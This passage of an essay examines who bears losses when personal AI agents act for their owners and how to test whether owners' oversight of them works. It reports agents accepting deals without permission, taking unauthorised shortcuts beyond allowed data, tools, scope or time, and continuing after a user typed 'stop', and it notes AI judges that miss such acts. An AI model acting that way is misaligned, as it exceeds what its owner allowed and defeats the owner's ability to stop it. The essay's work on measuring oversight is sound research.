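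The word "used" means the law also covers owners. If the journalist's agent sends an editor's private remarks to a rival magazine and the editor sues her in California, she can't defend herself by saying that the agent acted while she was asleep. She could still argue that she had no reason to expect the disclosure.

### Terms of service, and what courts have decided

Providers use their terms to move responsibility to the user. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 required users to check output for accuracy before using it, with human review where appropriate. They also capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or a year's payments for the service, whichever was larger. The duty to check makes sense for a chatbot's draft, but a user may have no chance to check an email that an agent sends itself.

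Warnings can also shift responsibility, but they create evidence against the company. The NZ Herald reported in 2025 that, in OpenAI's own tests, an earlier agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have. A company that publishes such a figure can argue that users accepted the risk, but it would find it harder to argue that it couldn't foresee the agent acting without approval.

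Courts don't enforce every contract term. In the EU, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. In California, a contract can't excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of the law. Courts there are more likely to enforce a cap on liability for ordinary carelessness, which matters most for people with large losses.

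Two recent cases raise related questions, but neither is about who pays when an assistant buys the wrong thing for its owner. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app, which she blamed for her son's suicide. The parties settled before a jury heard the claims. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025, is about whether a shopping agent may enter Amazon's site on a customer's behalf.

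The Consumer Bankers Association wrote in January 2026 that federal and most state regulators had given no specific guidance on AI agents that make payments, and that it did not expect them to act quickly. Participants in its symposium said existing law might still apply, because presenting an agent as the consumer's own while it secretly favours a third party could be a deceptive practice.

### The keyboard sale, step by step

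Matt Robb's sale took place in Toronto, so the American and European rules don't govern it directly, but it is still a good test of the procedure.

The losses were small. The buyer lost an evening and the cost of the trip, while Robb got a bad rating and lost control over who had his address. No payment went wrong, so bank and card rules do not apply. That leaves three relationships to consider: the buyer and Robb, Robb and Meta, and the buyer and Meta.

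Robb and the buyer may have made a binding sale. Ontario law recognises contracts formed between a person and an electronic agent. Robb denies that he meant to let Muse accept offers, but the buyer saw an acceptance from Robb's own account with no sign that software had written it, which is a strong argument for apparent authority. In the closest Canadian decision, from 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger for wrong fare information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada was a business with its own website, and a court might expect less of a man selling a CA$15 keyboard.

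Robb's claim against Meta depends on what "Allow Always" covered. Meta could point to that choice and to the address in his template. Robb could answer that permission to message buyers doesn't obviously include permission to make a deal. No settled rule resolves this, and according to Mondaq's alert, American disputes of this kind will probably depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The buyer's claim against Meta is even weaker, because he never chose Muse, and Canadian courts rarely award damages for careless conduct that costs someone only money.

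Small changes to the facts lead to quite different results:

| If instead | Rule | Who probably bears the loss | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lived in Ohio, and the agent overspent on a keyboard with his debit card | Regulation E | Robb | Whether software counts as a person he gave the card to |
| He paid by credit card, and the shop sent the wrong model | Regulation Z | The shop | Very little |
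| He lived in California, and the buyer sued him for the trip | Contract law and AB 316 | Robb | Whether his permission covered accepting offers |
| He lived in Berlin, got a similar agent in 2027, and the visitor attacked him | Product Liability Directive | The attacker, and perhaps the provider | Whether giving out an address too early is a safety defect |

A buyer in the EU would have one more argument. Rida notes that people there must be told when they are dealing with an AI. A provider whose agent sends "Yep I'm here!" in its owner's name, without any label, would have trouble meeting that duty.

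### Who should pay

One reason to leave the loss with the user is that the provider can't tell whether she wanted Thursday or Friday unless she makes it clear. She also chose the assistant, enjoys the time it saves, and can set a low spending limit. The merchant needs to be able to rely on the order. If the provider refunded every purchase its users regretted, they would have less reason to write careful instructions, and some would lie. Suresh expects merchants to face false claims that "my agent went rogue". Providers might also protect themselves by asking users to approve everything, which would lead users to approve requests out of habit again.

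The case for provider liability is that the provider can prevent mistakes cheaply. Suppose an agent places 10 million orders a year, an unclear confirmation screen makes one in 2,000 wrong, and each mistake costs $40. Users lose 5,000 × $40 = $200,000 a year, and fixing the screen would cost the provider $100,000. Few users will sue over $40 or know that thousands of others had the same problem. The provider therefore saves money by leaving the screen alone unless it bears the loss, in which case the fix pays for itself in six months.

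Concern for its reputation might push the provider the same way, as it may have pushed Meta after Robb's complaint, but most people's complaints don't reach the newspapers.

The two arguments apply to different mistakes. When the agent departs from a clear recorded instruction, the provider should pay, as American Express has offered to do for its cardholders. When the agent carries out an instruction that its owner later regrets, the owner should pay. The real dispute is over vague permissions, where the provider has the weaker case because it wrote the permission screen and decided whether the agent would ask before acting on a doubtful interpretation. Meta, rather than Robb, should therefore have paid for the buyer's wasted trip.

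## Testing whether the oversight works

Arguments about who should be held responsible for an assistant's mistake often assume that the wearer could have stopped it. A tester can check this before anything goes wrong by planting harmless mistakes and recording which ones the wearer stops. The tester might be the provider, a consumer organisation, or a friend of the wearer.

### What the wearer needs

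Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be reducing risk. They conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has:

- causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least its effects
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about it
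- self-control: she can decide what to do and follow through, which is hard if she is exhausted or the task is so dull that her mind wanders
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk

A control that only seems to work doesn't give the person overseeing the assistant causal power. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and give the example of a broken stop button. Summer Yue's typed "stop" messages to OpenClaw had the same fault. Sterz and colleagues derive their conditions for effective oversight from conceptual work and don't specify how much of each is enough, so a tester has to decide what counts as a pass.

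*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks these conditions into parts that are easier to check. To monitor a system, a person has to get the right information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority and skill to act, and the intervention has to be practical at that moment. For a worn assistant, this leads to the following questions.

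| What she needs | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop it | Does stopping it also cancel scheduled runs and work on a server? | Stop it halfway through an errand, from her phone, and check the sent folder an hour later |
| Information in time | Does a screen, sound or vibration reach her before the act takes effect? | Time the gap for each kind of act |
| Noticing | Does she catch a mistake while walking, cooking or talking? | Plant errors at those moments |
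| Interpreting | Can she tell a wrong act from a right one? | Ask her to describe what the assistant is about to do |
| Self-control | Does she still look after two months? | Repeat the test |
| Fitting intentions | Does she want to stop this act? | Include errors that harm only other people |

Testers could easily overlook the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to prevent unfair decisions and also invite only the best candidates, and the second task can weaken her commitment to the first. A wearer has a similar conflict when her assistant helps her at someone else's expense. If it puts a friend's private remark into a useful briefing, she may notice and leave it in.

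Gaube and colleagues also apply their framework to automated insulin pumps. With these pumps, clinicians and the manufacturer back up the wearer by looking for slower trends in the stored data, with routine clinical reviews every quarter. The owner of a personal assistant has no clinician, so her tester should also read a month of the log for slow patterns like the declined student meetings in Baum and colleagues' example.

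### Planting errors

The test has five steps:

1. Take a week of the assistant's log, the sent folder, the bank statement and the calendar, and list every kind of act. For each, write down how far the assistant may go alone, how the wearer would learn of a mistake, and how long she would have to stop it. If she has no way to stop an act that should need her approval, the oversight of that act has already failed.
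2. Choose about 20 errors, mostly in acts that send, spend or share something.
3. Have someone else plant them, at times the wearer doesn't know.
4. For each error, record whether she noticed it, when, and whether she stopped it before it took effect. Also count the correct acts she stopped, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error.
5. Repeat the test with new errors after about two months.

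A good test uses tempting errors that an agent might really make. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) presents 648 test tasks, each of which an agent can complete by a permitted but laborious route or by an unauthorised shortcut. The shortcuts go beyond the data, tools, scope or time the user allowed. Versions for the journalist's assistant might look like this.

| Limit | Errand | Planted error |
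|---|---|---|
| Data | Answer an editor's question about a draft | It also quotes from the notes that name a source |
| Tools | Buy printer paper with the credit card | It spends store credit |
| Scope | Bill one magazine | It also sends a reminder to another client |
| Time | Look for concert tickets until Friday | It buys one on Saturday |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes another failure that any such test should cover, in which the agent continues after the user has tried to interrupt it.

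A provider can insert wrong actions directly into the assistant's work. A friend usually can't, but she can plant wrong facts where the assistant will find them, such as an old fee in the journalist's price list, and see whether the mistake reaches the invoice and whether the journalist catches it. Every message and payment in the test should go to accounts the tester controls. The journalist also has to agree to the test beforehand, which puts her on guard, so she probably catches more mistakes than she normally would.

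Suppose a user notices 14 of 20 errors and stops 8 of them in time. The assistant should wait longer before acting, because she noticed six errors too late, and its notices should be clearer, because she missed the other six. With so few errors, the share she would stop in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Even at 64%, she would fail to stop more than a third of errors, so she shouldn't be the only safeguard on anything serious.

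Asking a user how well she oversees her assistant can't replace testing her. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study in which 12 people described their everyday AI use, found that lapses in oversight often happened without the user being aware of them. A tester can check for this by comparing the errors a user misses with her answer to a survey question from *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which asks how easy it would be to notice a given type of failure. If she answers "very easy" about errors she has just missed, she is relying on oversight that doesn't work for those errors.

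Repeating the test matters because people get used to a system that works. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is reliable. If nothing goes wrong for some time, this can become what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". A test in the first week would therefore measure a new owner's oversight when she is most careful.

But a test of one person can detect only a large decline. If the journalist notices 14 of 20 errors in the first round and 8 of 20 in the second, a difference at least that big would arise by chance about one time in nine. Planting more errors would make the result more precise but would also make her more alert. The test may also train her. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people got better at spotting a system's errors after practising on them. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of habit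 should therefore hold back the detailed results until the second round, unless the first reveals something dangerous.

A high score on an oversight test covers only the kinds of error the tester thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, because an agent's value comes from handling tasks that nobody specified.

### How much a clean record proves

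Planted errors test the wearer. To test the assistant, someone has to check its real acts and count the ones it had no permission for. Suppose she checks n acts and finds none. If the true rate of unapproved acts is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

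VisionClaw's averages imply about 32 operations a day, so 300 operations without an unapproved act would take a little over nine days. The true rate of unapproved acts could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, which is about one every three days.

A busier assistant doesn't shorten the test. It produces more acts to check, but the same error rate per act then means more errors a day, and the two effects cancel. After t days of checks that find no unapproved acts, the assistant could still be making one every t/3 days. Ruling out one a month therefore takes three clean months, and ruling out one a year takes three years. The wearer can save work by checking only messages and payments and skipping the hundreds of file reads in between. Nine clean days of these checks put the same daily limit on unapproved messages and payments as nine clean days of checking everything.

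Three things weaken the result:

- The checker may miss some unapproved acts. If she would spot only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.
- The rate may change. A new version of the software is in effect a new assistant, so the count has to start again.
- Errors tend to come with new tasks. Yue's agent behaved well on a dummy inbox, and a clean fortnight of invoices is no evidence about the first holiday the agent books.

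If she finds one unapproved act among the 300, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or one every two days.

A group can collect evidence much faster than one person. If 1,000 volunteers use an assistant for nine days and it takes no unapproved action, the average rate of such actions is probably at most about one per person every eight years. The rate could still be much higher for a few people because of their settings or the errands they give the assistant.

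### Letting a model play the user

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated phone for testing assistants that offer help unasked. In one example, a user with a half-finished shopping list gets a text from a roommate saying the soap has run out, and a good assistant offers to add soap to the list.

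The simulated user has to use the phone roughly as a person would. To send an email, it opens the app, starts a message, fills in the recipient and sends it. It sees only the beginning of each notification, while the assistant sees the full text and can access every app directly. Until the user accepts a proposal, the assistant may only read, wait or make a proposal. After that, it does the whole job alone, then reports back.

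The benchmark has 143 scenarios involving email, calendars, shopping, taxis and similar apps. Each assistant attempted each one four times. The researchers measured how often it achieved what the user wanted, how often it interrupted with a proposal, and how many of its proposals the user accepted.

| Assistant | Success rate | Success in all four runs | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
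|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a small model | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% |

These models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to assistants on sale now. But the models succeeded in all four runs of a task less often than their overall success rates might suggest, so one successful try doesn't show that an assistant can do a task reliably.

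For 17.8% of Claude's proposals and 23.4% of GPT-5's, the simulated user went to read the relevant email instead of accepting or rejecting the proposal right away. Nathani and colleagues treat this as a sign that the assistant asked too early. But a careful overseer should also check before deciding, so an assistant that learned to avoid these checks might learn to ask in ways that people approve without looking.

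The environment tests whether help is welcome and works, but it doesn't test oversight. The researchers instructed the simulated user to be strict and reject vague offers, and it can't watch or stop a job after accepting it. They acknowledge that the simulated user doesn't get tired, multitask or vary in how much it trusts the assistant. The scenarios include no banking and no tasks that last several days.

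The results also depend on which model plays the user. On a subset of 50 scenarios, GPT-5-mini as the user accepted 70.7% of GPT-5's proposals, while Claude accepted 34.7%. Changing the user model barely affected how the assistants ranked on acceptance but did change how they ranked on success, although Nathani and colleagues write that the ranking stayed the same. On success, Gemini 3 Flash came third of four with GPT-5-mini as the user and first with the small model Qwen 3 4B as the user.

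Two studies comparing simulated users with real people also found that the simulations misjudge agents' performance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulated ones. The simulated users made the tasks too easy, which inflated the agents' success rates, and gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do simulated shopping tasks with an agent. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, so a tester can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated users represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, which is a particular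 concern for assistants that people talk to.

### AI judges

Researchers also use models to grade the results, and these judges can miss the fault that oversight is supposed to catch. In Oh and colleagues' simulated weeks, AI judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for technical competence. Yet it went exactly as far as its user wanted in only about half of the tasks. The judges' trust ratings largely followed the quality of the work (r = 0.70), whereas people who read similar logs lost trust after a single unapproved act.

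AI judges seem to do better with a narrower question. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), they had to decide whether an agent had exceeded its permission, and in a validation sample they agreed with a human 97% of the time. That figure depends on how common overstepping was in the sample. In a real log where one act in 100 is unapproved, a judge that passed every act would agree with a human 99% of the time while catching no violations. The paper also describes a case in which the judge counted something as permitted because of the context, while the human read the permission more narrowly. It recommends using several human reviewers and developing more rule-based detectors.

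A personal assistant needs an AI judge only for actions that fixed rules can't settle, and the judge's score at catching planted errors should be recorded before anyone relies on the judge. A person still has to read some of the actions the judge approved, because otherwise nobody would find its mistakes.

### Three months of oversight as a job

Few studies follow people for months as they oversee an AI system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) reports on eight tutors of a university statistics course. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers sat in on the weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

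The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the work, though one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They complained that it was repetitive, that it cut them off from the students, and that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

In week 9 the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, receive comments on their feedback and message students. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing best. They still didn't know whether their work mattered, and they wanted to see the assistant change more often in response to it.

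They also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that he had judged the same behaviour a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show such disagreements, but someone has to set the standard.

The study had only eight participants, who used the new interface for about three weeks. It measured how the work felt, not how many errors the tutors caught. Dull work may still affect how many errors people catch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects interesting work with the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require, and suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

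Some of this applies in private life too. Reading an assistant's log is at least as repetitive as reading student chats, so the journalist needs a filter that shows only messages, payments and anything that affects another person. She will also give up correcting the assistant if nothing seems to change, so after each correction the assistant should show her the rule it stored and tell her the next time it follows that rule.

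The missing standard is less of a problem for someone who lives alone, because she decides what her assistant should do. The problem returns in a shared household, for example when one partner wants the assistant to accept invitations and the other doesn't.

The journalist lacks the structure the tutors had, which included a quota, weekly meetings, colleagues to ask and a job that required the work. She reviews her log after dinner, if at all, and nobody notices when she stops. She can copy a little of that structure by choosing five acts every Sunday and going through the odd ones with a friend, though the friend would then see other people's messages. Even so, a routine that depends on willpower will often lapse.

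### Who could check the products

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but even for these systems there is no settled way to test whether oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. In the second, the auditor runs an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and records whether they detect errors and intervene correctly.

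A checklist takes little effort, but a product can pass it and still fail its user. For example, when a stranger came to Matt Robb's building, Muse had approval settings, a log and a way to withdraw permission. An experiment can measure whether the oversight works, but it needs people trained in such studies, and the result may not apply to other users or uses. Langer and colleagues add that nobody knows how often to repeat either kind of check. They warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

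They suggest combining the approaches by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. For consumer assistants, the division could be simpler. A checklist can verify facts about the software, such as whether a stop command cancels scheduled runs and whether a system outside the model writes the log. Planted errors can test everything that depends on what people notice.

Most personal assistants fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, so its oversight duty gives no auditor a reason to look at them. Several bodies could do part of the job:

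- Providers have the most data and can plant errors in the live product with volunteers. Anthropic's trial of dangerous commands was similar. Because a provider has a stake in the outcome, an outside body would need access to the raw results.
- Privacy regulators can take devices apart, as Hamburg's did with Meta's glasses, but their powers concern personal data. An invoice for the wrong amount isn't their business.
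- Card networks already register agents, but they see only payments.
- Consumer organisations can buy the products like anyone else and recruit ordinary owners.

Consumer organisations seem best placed to run the first tests, because they can plant wrong facts without a provider's help. Testing 50 owners with 20 errors each would give them 1,000 results from which to estimate the share of errors that people stop. The margin of error would be about three percentage points, or somewhat wider after accounting for differences between owners. They could publish the figure next to the battery life, with the software version they tested, and rerun a few of the errors after each large update.

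Such a panel could also test whether the people around the owner know that the device is on, which no owner can judge alone. After a dinner at which one guest wore the glasses or wristband, the tester would ask the others whether it had been listening, how they could tell, and whether they had felt able to object.
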